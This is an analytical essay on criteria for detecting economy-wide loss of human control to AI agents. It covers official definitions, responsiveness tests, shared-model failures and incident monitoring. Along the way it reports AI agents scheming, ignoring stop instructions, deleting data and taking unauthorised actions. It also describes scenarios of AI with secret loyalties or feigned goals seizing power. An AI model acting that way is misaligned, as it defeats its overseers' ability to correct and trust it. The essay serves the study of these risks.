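# Criteria for judging when AI systems have taken a whole economy out of human control

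## What local and economy-wide loss of control mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most authors use the term for cases where a company loses control of one system, or a group of systems working together, that it built or runs. Fewer have asked whether people could lose the power to steer an entire economy because AI systems make so many of its decisions. Nobody has settled what evidence would show that failures inside single firms had grown into a loss of control over the whole economy.

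A food wholesaler hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as placing orders or changing records, as well as give answers. The agent is allowed to spend up to 20,000 euros a day, but one morning it orders 90,000 euros' worth of frozen fish. A buyer sees the confirmations, cancels what she can and switches the agent off within an hour. For the rest of the week, she and two colleagues order by telephone, as they used to. The firm loses some money, but its customers notice nothing.

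Suppose that most of the country's food distributors buy through agents of this sort. The human buyers have moved to other jobs, the suppliers have closed their telephone lines, and the shops keep only three days' stock because the agents refill them dependably. Every distributor still has a working off switch, but none can use it without emptying the shops.

The wholesaler had delegated its purchasing, meaning it gave the decision to an AI system but kept the ability to check it, change it and take it back. Oversight is the checking, done by someone who watches what the system does and can step in. AI agents tend to get little of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an AI agent as one that plans, adapts and acts over several steps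 "with little to no human oversight". If oversight is weak from the start, keeping control depends heavily on being able to take the decision back.

Local loss of control means that the people responsible for an organisation, or for one workflow within it, can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that run it. A workflow is a bounded set of tasks, such as purchasing or customer refunds. The fish order was a local loss that lasted less than an hour. Economy-wide loss of control means that people can no longer redirect, through any of their usual means, what an economy produces and for whom, and have no workable way to regain that ability.

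That is a demanding definition. A thousand wholesalers could each have a bad morning in the same year without coming close to meeting it, as long as each could fall back on the telephone. Dependence alone does not meet it either. Switching off the electricity grid would empty the shops in any modern country, but people still decide which power stations feed the grid and who pays for it. The nationwide food example so far describes deep dependence in one sector and leaves open whether anyone has lost control. People are still in control if the agents order less fish when shoppers want less of it, or if the lorries go to a flooded region when the government directs deliveries there. If neither happens, people have lost control of the food supply, though perhaps not of the rest of the economy.

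### The official definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus on what the term covers. Some are very broad. A 2025 bill introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats even a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails as technically a case. Before sorting scenarios into degrees of loss, Stix and colleagues therefore looked most closely at two definitions developed through long consultation among experts and officials.

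One definition is in the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The other definition comes from a series of scientific assessments that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also introduced a distinction that matters for economies, between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems whose decision-making is too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,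 2026) reworded the definition and narrowed the discussion. The table compares these texts with the Singapore Consensus.

| Text | What people lose | Condition on recovery | Passive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, as Stix and colleagues quote it | The ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | None | Not distinguished from active loss |
| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | Control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | "no clear path to regaining control" | Included |
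| Bengio and colleagues, second edition | Control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | "either extremely costly or impossible" in the chapter; the 2025 wording in the glossary | Defined, but outside the chapter |
| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus | Control over advanced AI systems | "no clear path to regaining control" | Included |

The Code's definition gives an odd result in the food example. The fish order counts as a loss of control because the wholesaler could not reliably direct its agent. Stix and colleagues likewise conclude that the definition would cover a real event in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The nationwide version is harder to classify, because each distributor can direct its agent on an ordinary day and can shut it down on any day. Read literally, the definition implies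 that nobody has lost control. One could argue that an ability no manager would dare to use hardly counts, but the quoted wording does not settle this.

The 2025 Report's condition on recovery excludes the fish order, since the way back was obvious and took an hour. It may also exclude the nationwide case, because a distributor that wants to be rid of its agent has a clear way to do so: it can press the switch. It holds back because of the consequences. The 2026 wording, which includes "extremely costly", therefore suits an economy better, although the definition doesn't say how costly or for whom. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it limits attention to catastrophic and existential risks. A fortnight of bare shelves in one country might well not be severe enough to count.

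The second edition also separates active from passive loss more sharply than its recovery clause suggests. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues confine the chapter to active loss. They describe passive loss as broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance, and refer readers to a later section on human autonomy for a partial treatment of similar scenarios. That section is about individuals. It reports, for instance, that clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, and that people in an experiment with 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings are relevant to whether a purchasing manager would catch a bad order, but not to whether a country could feed itself without the agents. The neighbouring section on labour markets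 covers jobs and wages, so no section is devoted to a whole economy's over-reliance on AI.

This narrowing follows from the 2026 account's three conditions for active loss: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use those abilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. An investigator can look for the abilities and the propensity by testing a model. Only the deployment environment concerns the economy, through the importance of what a system touches (energy grids and financial systems are among the examples), its access to resources and the permissions it holds. The food agents would score high on importance, access and permissions, but the distributors would be stuck even if the agents had no ability to deceive and no inclination to resist anyone.

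Of the four texts, the Singapore Consensus comes closest to the economic case. The 2025 version, as Stix and colleagues quote it, spoke of "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do). The 2026 version drops the reference to AGI. It also allows that control could be lost through gradual, systemic change as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, which is known as gradual disempowerment, and it calls for discussion of how to keep meaningful human control over institutions. But nearly all the measurements it proposes are of AI systems, covering whether they can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. A separate list of research priorities, headed "AI agents in the economy", addresses the concern that unreliable and insecure agents are holding back adoption.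 The remedies include confining agents to closed test environments and protecting them from hidden malicious instructions. These measures would help the fish wholesaler, but they would not show a finance ministry whether the country had come to depend on agents it could no longer steer.

### Whose control, and over what

The definitions also differ on who loses control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the developer loses control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a human operator loses control when they can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. The Singapore text refers to human control in general, and the Safety Reports refer to "anyone's control".

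*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. In an economy, the company that built the purchasing model may steer it exactly as it wishes, and the distributors may be content because their agents cut costs, while shoppers and elected officials find that nothing they do changes what reaches the shelves. The paper adds that losing control at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it higher up. The wholesaler, for example, lost control of its purchasing agent but kept control of the firm.

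Chin and colleagues also give the clearest account of what the official definitions leave out. They argue that writers usually treat loss of control as an inability to constrain the AI, and seldom as a loss of control over the things people care about, including a reliable supply of food. In their view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. For example, an agent could cause such disruption by ordering the wrong goods for half the country, even if it had no goals of its own.

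None of the official definitions can be used to say when an economy is out of control, because each is about control of one or more AI systems. A definition for an economy would also need to specify how many organisations are involved, which of their decisions, how much of what people live on is affected, and for how long. Leaving this out is reasonable in texts written mainly for those who build, test and regulate models. But the definitions are hard to apply to a national food supply, because the number of uncontrolled agents, however high, is a poor measure of whether people can still get the food they want to the places they want it.

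The omission also matters in practice. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) considered what might happen if AI systems came to run significant parts of the economy. They thought a gradual takeover was more plausible than a sudden one, and that people might not notice the loss of control until society depended almost entirely on the systems and control was difficult or impossible to regain. They raised this as a concern about the future and gave no measurements. If they are right about the order of events, a criterion that detects only the final state would detect it too late to be useful.

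### Four questions about an economy

The definition of economy-wide loss raises the questions of whether the economy still responds to people and whether they could take back control. To understand how a country might get there from scattered local failures, we also need to ask whether those failures are connected and whether people still make the decisions.

Suppose that forty distributors' agents place wrong orders in the same week. The mistakes could be unrelated, in which case nearby distributors can cover the gaps. They could also have a common cause, which is one fault that makes many organisations fail together, such as a faulty update to a model that all forty agents run on. The failure becomes systemic when it reaches many organisations, through a common cause or by spreading from one to the next, and the organisations outside it cannot absorb it. People may still be firmly in control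 during a systemic failure, as they would be if the developer withdrew the update by evening and orders returned to normal.

It is hard to observe whether people still make the decisions. A purchasing manager who approves three thousand orders a day with a click is probably no longer deciding on them. But a firm whose staff never look at a single order may still choose its suppliers, set its spending limits and change both when it likes. Control depends on which decisions people have handed over and whether the ones they still make have any effect. People can delegate a great deal and remain in control, provided they can take the decisions back.

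The official definitions help most with the third question, whether people could take control back, because they include clauses on recovery. For an economy, reversibility means that people could take back a delegated function in time and at a bearable cost. The food distributors would have to resume buying by hand before three days' stock ran out. They would need more than a working off switch. They would also need people who know how to buy, suppliers willing to take the orders, and records that someone can read without the agents. A distributor might learn a good deal about whether it could do this by trying to run one depot without the agent for a week.

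The last question is whether production and distribution still change when shoppers change what they buy, workers refuse certain jobs, owners move their money or parliaments pass laws. The economy may respond to some of these actions and not to others. The food agents, for example, might follow sales figures closely and so serve anyone with money to spend, while a law that reserves supplies for hospitals has no effect on them. People could then still redirect the food supply through spending but not through legislation. This would fall short of economy-wide loss of control but would be serious for the hospitals.

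## What it means for people to control an economy

Judging whether people have lost control of an economy requires a definition of control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any of several states that would satisfy them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or the result of a lottery, because nobody can reliably win one without cheating. Similarly, a finance minister does not show control by setting a mathematically impossible goal, such as every household earning more than the average, or by taking credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

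The definition distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve that goal. The two can overlap. For example, the US government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system that did it, along with up to 400,000 workers. The overlap is even greater in an economy, since many of the households that want food also earn wages by growing, moving or selling it.

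Chin and colleagues express the relation as a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. People control a goal if the value is "yes" for some system available to them. A country might therefore control its inflation but not its rents, and a single verdict on "the economy" would hide the difference. In the paper's account, those who set a goal decide what counts as reliable. A legislature that requires a tax to raise 95 per cent of the forecast revenue and one that is content with 60 per cent could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same tax office.

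### Four requirements

The paper sets out four requirements for control and draws heavily on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback.

People must be able to set goals, and to replace goals that fail or stop serving their purpose. Some goals serve other goals. A central bank that wants stable prices chooses an interest rate to achieve them, then buys or sells bonds to reach that rate. If prices keep rising, it must be able to choose another rate. A deadlocked parliament has lost the ability to set or replace goals on the disputed question, even if every ministry still works. Chin and colleagues describe a less visible failure in companies that adopt plans drafted by AI systems. Such systems tend to favour what is easy to measure over a short period, such as cost reduction or market share, so a company's stated objectives can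 drift away from what its people value without any one decision being clearly wrong.

Achieving a goal takes a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The central bank reads the price figures, chooses an interest rate, puts it into effect and reads the next figures. The loop can fail if the figures arrive late or leave out part of the population, if the committee cannot agree, or if the rate rise comes after the damage is done. Deciding well also takes a good model of the system being regulated, a point the paper takes from a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby. In an automated economy, a bank that has learned how human borrowers react to a rate rise may predict badly what AI purchasing and investment agents will do.

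The system also needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it, which Ashby called requisite variety. Capacity includes speed and frequency as well as strength. A heating system that reads the temperature once a year won't keep a room warm, however powerful its boiler. One of the paper's examples is courts overwhelmed by fake evidence made by AI. A judge who can expose any single forgery may be unable to expose a thousand in a month. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. If a competition authority has the legal power to break up a company but habitually doesn't use it, firms have little reason to take that power into account.

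The parts of the system must also pursue goals that are compatible with those of the whole, though they need not share them. A delivery driver may work only to buy a guitar, but the company can set routes and bonuses so that he earns more by delivering on time. Market economies similarly rely on firms pursuing profit within limits set by law, tax and competition. This arrangement fails when the reward is tied to a proxy for the goal. If the company pays for each barcode scanned at the right address, the driver can scan the parcel and keep it. Parts can also interact badly. Two booksellers on Amazon used repricing systems that reacted to each other and drove the price of one book above $23 million.

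Capacity and alignment often conflict. Rules that keep firms compliant also limit what those firms can do in an emergency, so an economy of very compliant firms might cope badly with a drought.

### The means by which people steer

Chin and colleagues find that humanity as a whole has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions through culture, markets and competition between ideas. The paper still finds cases of collective control. People detected that CFC emissions were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban the chemicals and enforced the ban, and the layer has gradually recovered. In doing so, they changed what factories made across much of the world, although nobody was in charge of all the factories.

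Most of the paper's other examples at this scale are about war, religion, online persuasion and dependence on a few AI companies. The paper leaves markets and state finances, among other domains, to further work. Applying its requirements to an economy therefore means examining the ordinary ways people influence production and working out what each would look like when it works and when it fails.

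| Means | A working response | A failed response |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Shoppers buy less fish and more beans, and importers and farms soon shift the same way | Sales change, but orders and planting do not |
| Work and strikes | Drivers stop work, deliveries stop, and the employer negotiates | Deliveries continue without the drivers, and their terms stay as they were |
| Ownership | Shareholders replace the board, and the firm invests in different things | The new board inherits systems that it cannot redirect |
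| Management | A manager drops a supplier, and the orders go elsewhere | The purchasing system keeps buying from the same supplier through an intermediary |
| Courts | A judge forbids a practice, and the firm ends it and pays compensation | The practice reappears under another contract before the next hearing |
| Regulation | A safety rule takes effect, and the products on sale change | The paperwork changes, and the products do not |
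| Taxes | A tax on sugar raises revenue, and drinks makers use less sugar | Firms rearrange production into untaxed forms faster than parliament can redefine the tax |
| Monetary policy | The central bank raises interest rates, and borrowing and spending slow | Firms' systems go on borrowing and investing at the same pace |

The same visible failure can have different causes. If orders don't reflect what shoppers buy, the purchasing agents may be reading stock levels but not sales, which is a fault in sensing. Or they may be reading sales correctly but pursuing a different goal, which is a fault in alignment. A retailer could perhaps repair a data feed in a day, but it would have much more trouble correcting agents that half the industry had tuned to reduce warehouse costs. The failed tax is mostly a problem of capacity, since parliament knows what it wants but cannot write amendments quickly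 enough.

People can also turn to another means of control when one fails. Drivers whose strike has no effect can vote for a party that promises a new labour law, and customers can boycott a firm that ignores a court. People therefore lose control of a whole economy only if more than one of the means in the table fails.

Some writers would have people control the economy mainly through their spending. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a fully automated economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy. It draws on the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that one form of central optimisation is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents. This form sets a price of zero on goods that circulate only inside the production system. If so, households could in principle steer production equally well whether competing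 firms or one central program ran the factories.

The result describes the best outcome but not how to reach it. For that, the paper offers the design criterion that each adjustment to the economy should stay in line with the direction that most increases consumption weighted by price. If the same resources could make either 100 more loaves at 2 euros each or one more watch at 300 euros, the loaves would add 200 euros of consumption and the watch 300, so the criterion favours the watch, even if the people who want bread are hungry. A household with no money has no influence. In an economy with no paid work, people would need income from ownership or public payments before they could steer anything by shopping, and both depend on courts, taxes and legislation continuing to work.

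### The responsiveness test

The failures in the table suggest testing whether production still responds as it used to when people change a rule, a tax or household demand. Chin and colleagues offer no numerical measure of this, but their definition supports one, because people can reliably achieve a goal only if their actions have predictable effects.

An investigator would need a record of how production responded to a similar change before AI systems took over the relevant decisions. The strength of the response is Δy/Δu, where Δu is the size of the change that people make and Δy is the change in production over a fixed period afterwards. The investigator compares its value now with its earlier value. Suppose a tax of 10 per cent on sugary drinks once cut their production by 8 per cent within a year, a response of −0.8. If the same tax now cuts production by 1 per cent, the response is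 −0.1, an eighth of its former strength. The response also has to come soon enough, since a cut that arrives after six years is of little use to a government that faces an election in four. It can also be too large, as it would be if the tax wiped out an industry that the government only wanted to shrink.

A weak response can have causes other than a loss of human control. Manufacturers may already have removed most of the sugar, shoppers may have grown richer, or the country may have started to import its drinks. Investigators can check for such causes by comparing firms that have delegated their decisions to AI agents with similar firms that have not. If the response has fallen just as far among distributors whose staff still order by telephone, the agents are probably not the cause. Investigators can also trace the change from sales to orders to production to find where it stopped. Governments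 can rarely run such tests as experiments, but they change taxes and rules every year, and investigators can use the records of those changes instead.

Those records mostly cover small changes. AI agents that manage food supplies may cope well with a 2 per cent shift in demand but still fail to divert half the country's food to hospitals. Good results in ordinary years show that routine steering works, but they are little evidence of how well it would work in an emergency.

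The test can also show that people have gained control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the case for expecting gradual disempowerment, argues that handing decisions to AI need not reduce human control. An AI that is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, could handle complex problems better than people do and so increase their effective control. In the food example, agents that sent lorries to a flooded region within an hour, where human dispatchers had needed two days, would make the government better able to get what it wants. This is a good reason not to measure lost control by the amount of delegation. However, the gain depends on the AI being aligned, and the speed of the lorries does not show whether the dispatchers could take the work back.

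The responsiveness test can miss a loss of control when AI systems influence what people want. Chin and colleagues warn that recommendation systems now help to decide which ideas reach people, and that the goals which emerge may drift from those that people would choose on reflection. They cite a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of X, in which turning on the platform's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This does not show that similar systems can reshape demand for groceries. But if they could, an economy might pass the test because production followed demand perfectly, even though the sellers' own systems created much of that demand. Advertisers have always tried to create demand, so an investigator would have to show that sellers' influence had grown, perhaps by comparing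 what people buy with what they say they want when no one is selling to them.

### The objection that nobody is in control

No one controls a market economy. Millions of buyers and sellers act for their own reasons and together produce an outcome none of them chose. One might conclude that AI systems cannot take away control of an economy, because nobody had it. Chin and colleagues cite a general version of this objection from Lee (2021), who argues that we cannot lose control we never had. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but can never command it.

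Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about framing. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions without issuing commands, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Anyone who refuses to call this control still needs a way to distinguish a shepherd who can bring the flock home from one who cannot, or a central bank that can slow inflation from one that has tried and failed.

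On this account, people's control of a market economy is dispersed and partial. A shopper has a little, a large employer has more, and a finance ministry has more still, but all of them regularly fail to get the results they want. Losing control therefore means a fall from that modest level, since nobody ever had complete control.

Suppose a government cannot pay pensions without a new foreign loan. The lenders insist on lower pensions and a higher sales tax, and the government accepts both just after voters have rejected them. The voters can no longer set two important goals. Most other means of control still work: shops stock what people buy, strikes still stop the trains, and the new tax brings in money. In the notation used earlier, f(g, s) has changed from yes to no for the pension goal and stays at yes for many others. The account of dispersed control correctly treats this as a serious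 loss that falls far short of losing control of the whole economy.

The case also shows that a baseline set too late can miss an important change. An investigator who started the record a year after the loan would find that nothing had changed. Someone studying AI could make the same mistake by collecting data only after most firms had handed their purchasing to AI systems.

A badly run planned economy is a harder case for the reply. Suppose a ministry rewards factories for the number of tractors they report, and the factories report tractors that have no engines. The planners then send fuel to farms that cannot use it. Households have money, but the shops receive whatever the plan allots, so higher demand lengthens the queues without raising production. The state forbids strikes. This economy shows no loss of control by households when compared with its own past, because it never responded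 to them. If AI systems took over the ministry and did equally badly, a comparison with that baseline would still show nothing wrong.

The reply should therefore add that an investigator has to record how strongly an economy responds to people as well as whether that response has weakened, since an economy may never have been under its people's control. The case of the tractors is also a reason not to blame AI too quickly, because human planners produced this failure by themselves. The ministry received false reports and rewarded the factories for sending them, and planning itself was not to blame if Kantorovich's equivalence holds.

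### Whose control counts

The leaders of that planned economy could still have changed the plan, even though the people in the queue could not. Chin and colleagues note that a government can strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense, for instance by using AI to entrench its power. They add that several groups can lose control at once without anyone gaining it.

Concentrated power and a loss of human control to AI systems could look the same to an ordinary household, because in both cases what it buys, how it votes and whether its members strike have no effect on production. Power is concentrated if a few owners or officials still command the systems and get what they order, whereas people have lost control if nobody's instructions have any effect.

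*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how the concentration might happen. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and this dependence has spread power through society. The report considers AI systems that surpass top human experts and can do physical work through robots. A leader who replaced people with such systems, and made them loyal to him alone, would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Strikes might then achieve nothing, because AI workers would replace the strikers. The failed strike in the table is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are out of control, since they might be doing what their owner wants.

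In one of the report's scenarios, a president replaces government staff with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. Under such a government, a tax the president wanted might take effect within days, while a rule parliament wanted was never implemented. The responsiveness test would give opposite results depending on who made the change. The test should therefore include changes made by households, unions, legislatures and owners, with separate results for each.

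*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a guess that the gradual scenarios it criticises are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If that guess is even roughly right, the distinction matters, because a criterion that covered only the gradual passing of control to AI systems would miss a likelier way for most people to lose their say.

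The two situations may be difficult to tell apart. Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the public while advancing one person's aims. Outsiders might think the economy had stopped responding to anyone and blame the AI, unaware that somebody was still giving the orders. The opposite mistake is also possible. Forethought allows that someone might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals, and that the systems might later seize power from him. Until then, they would have followed his orders. A long record of obedience is therefore weak evidence that he is in control, especially if he has never ordered anything the systems had a reason to resist, such as handing a function back to people.

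Under a strict definition, an economy is still under human control if a dozen people can redirect all of it, but telling everyone else so would be misleading. How small a decisive coalition, the group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter, can become before "human control" loses its meaning is a political judgement, not something that can be measured. The loss may also be relative rather than absolute, if people's share of influence shrinks while their incomes rise. Any finding that people have lost control of an economy should therefore name the group that lost it and the goals it can no longer achieve, and say whether anyone else can still achieve theirs. For example, if parliament's law on hospital supplies has no effect, its members need to know whether they can summon an owner who could make the AI agents comply.

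## How to tell many separate failures from one systemic failure

If three hundred organisations lose control of an AI agent in the same month, the failures may be unrelated or may share a single cause. The public projects that monitor AI failures mostly count them, and the count would be the same in either case.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 newspapers in several countries reported the Observatory's figures. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gave more than 300 cases for July, almost twice June's total. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the total for the year so far at more than 1,600.

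### What the Observatory counts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, who built the Observatory, set out its method in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. They also included behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent deleting files after its user told it to stop.

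The team searched X for posts that mentioned an AI system, described suspicious behaviour or expressed shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence, normally a transcript or screenshot, and a judgement that mundane explanations are less plausible than scheming or something close to it. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

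That total depends heavily on the cutoff score Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182. The scoring is too imprecise for a one-point difference to mean much. When two human reviewers scored a test set of 52 posts, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77.

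The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9. Over the same months, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by 1.3. More talk about AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate a greater tendency to misbehave from more capable models, wider use of agents or a change in what people report. If firms ran five times as many agents in March as in October, each agent could have been as reliable as before.

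The July figures look less dramatic beside those from late winter. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 loss-of-control cases for July and 158 for June. July's rate of about ten a day is the same as in the 32 days to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, cases returned to their late-winter level after a quiet June. The count also depends on the dates chosen. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей* gives 338 cases for the thirty days from 9 July to 7 August.

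The method has other biases that matter when judging an economy. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and Eastern Eye notes that software developers posted most of the year's cases. The data therefore over-represent agents that write code and under-represent those in hospitals, government offices and, presumably, food depots. Confidentiality may also prevent employees from posting transcripts. An agent that misdirected a wholesaler's purchasing for a month would enter the data only if somebody noticed, took a screenshot and was free to publish it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher, but they can't say by how much.

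They also do not know how many interactions passed without trouble, so they cannot calculate a failure rate. Tests can supply that number. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes a UK government evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. But the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for agents at work in ordinary firms.

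### Why different monitors get different totals

Monitors also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that detects incidents from clusters of news articles about the same event (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figures, which included more than 300 cases, the OECD monitor created a single incident entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

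Editors of the AI Incident Database, who work largely from published reports, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, fewer than half the number that the Observatory logged in July alone. Atherton (2026), writing for the database, warns that the editors sometimes work through a backlog or research one subject systematically. That quarter's entries include a cluster from Kosovo and a number involving self-driving vehicles. An analyst who mistook the date of entry for the date of failure might wrongly conclude that failures had suddenly increased.

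Rules against double counting cause a more serious problem, because they can hide the events that matter most here. The AI Incident Database groups a new case under an existing one if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. The Observatory merges groups of posts that name the same AI product and the same type of action within 60 days, provided their wording is similar enough. Both rules make sense if the aim is to list each event once. But suppose a faulty update makes the purchasing agents at forty distributors delete their stock records, and forty managers post complaints about it. The Observatory might record one incident, or forty if the managers' wording differed enough. A finance ministry couldn't tell from either figure that forty firms had failed for one reason.

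The number of known failures can also rise because more people are looking for them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that after a news agency described AI agents gathering on an abandoned German wiki, volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had done the same. The volunteers could have found these sites even if the agents were no more active that week than before.

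An analyst could grade many AI failures on all the scales below without learning whether the failures were connected. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, grades each case in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by how far the agent overreached or deceived people. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues rate scenarios by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm).

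The warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* come closer, since they rise from isolated incidents in real use at Level 2 to patterns across deployments at Level 3. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) placed three recent incidents involving agents at Level 2. To justify a move to Level 3, an analyst needs a way to recognise a pattern.

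### One fault shared by many firms

A simple calculation shows how much a shared fault can change while the average count stays the same. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of their purchasing. If their failures are independent, the expected number is

100 × 0.01 = 1 failure a year.

If 100 firms each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, some years will have no failures and some will have two or three. Five or more firms will fail in the same year about once in 300 years. The probability that 20 or more fail in the same year is about 2.5 in 10²⁰, so this would almost certainly not happen even once in the age of the universe.

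Now suppose that all 100 firms use the same model and that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in it. Each firm has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the shared model fails and takes all 100 with it. The expected number is almost exactly what it was:

100 × 0.009 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 failure a year.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
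|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | About 1 |
| Average in a year when the shared model works | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance that 20 or more fail in one year | About 2.5 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 1,000 |

In 999 years out of 1,000, the economy with the shared model has slightly fewer failures than the other. A regulator who watched both for a decade would have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the shared fault, and would probably be unable to tell the two apart. The regulator would need about 400 years of records to distinguish an average of 0.9 failures a year from an average of 1, and would learn much more, much sooner, by asking each firm which model it uses.

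Engineers have long used a similar calculation for nuclear power stations, where three backup pumps add little protection if the same flood can stop all of them. The calculation for firms is simplified, because firms install updates on different days and set different spending limits, so one fault would rarely stop every firm. If a shared fault stopped 30 of the 100 firms and still accounted for a tenth of each firm's risk, it would happen about once in 300 years. Smaller shared failures would then be more frequent, and a regulator would have a better chance of seeing one before a large one happened.

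The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for purchasing agents. Research on algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms, gives some reason to take it seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of employers can make worse hiring decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any one of them would otherwise use. This can happen without a sudden fault, because an employer can gain by switching to the better algorithm while the group loses the benefit of having different opinions.

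Using different suppliers may offer less protection than it appears. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models chose at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

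This evidence comes from test questions and CVs, so it can't provide the missing figure. Giving the same wrong answer is also quite different from ordering the wrong food on the same morning. Still, a ministry shouldn't treat forty distributors with four model suppliers as four independent groups until somebody has tested how the models behave under the same unusual conditions.

### Failures that spread

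Firms can also make each other fail without sharing any software. For example, one distributor's agent buys up the frozen fish. Two others, finding none, order more chicken than their depots can store, and a haulier's planning agent then sends its lorries to the wrong towns.

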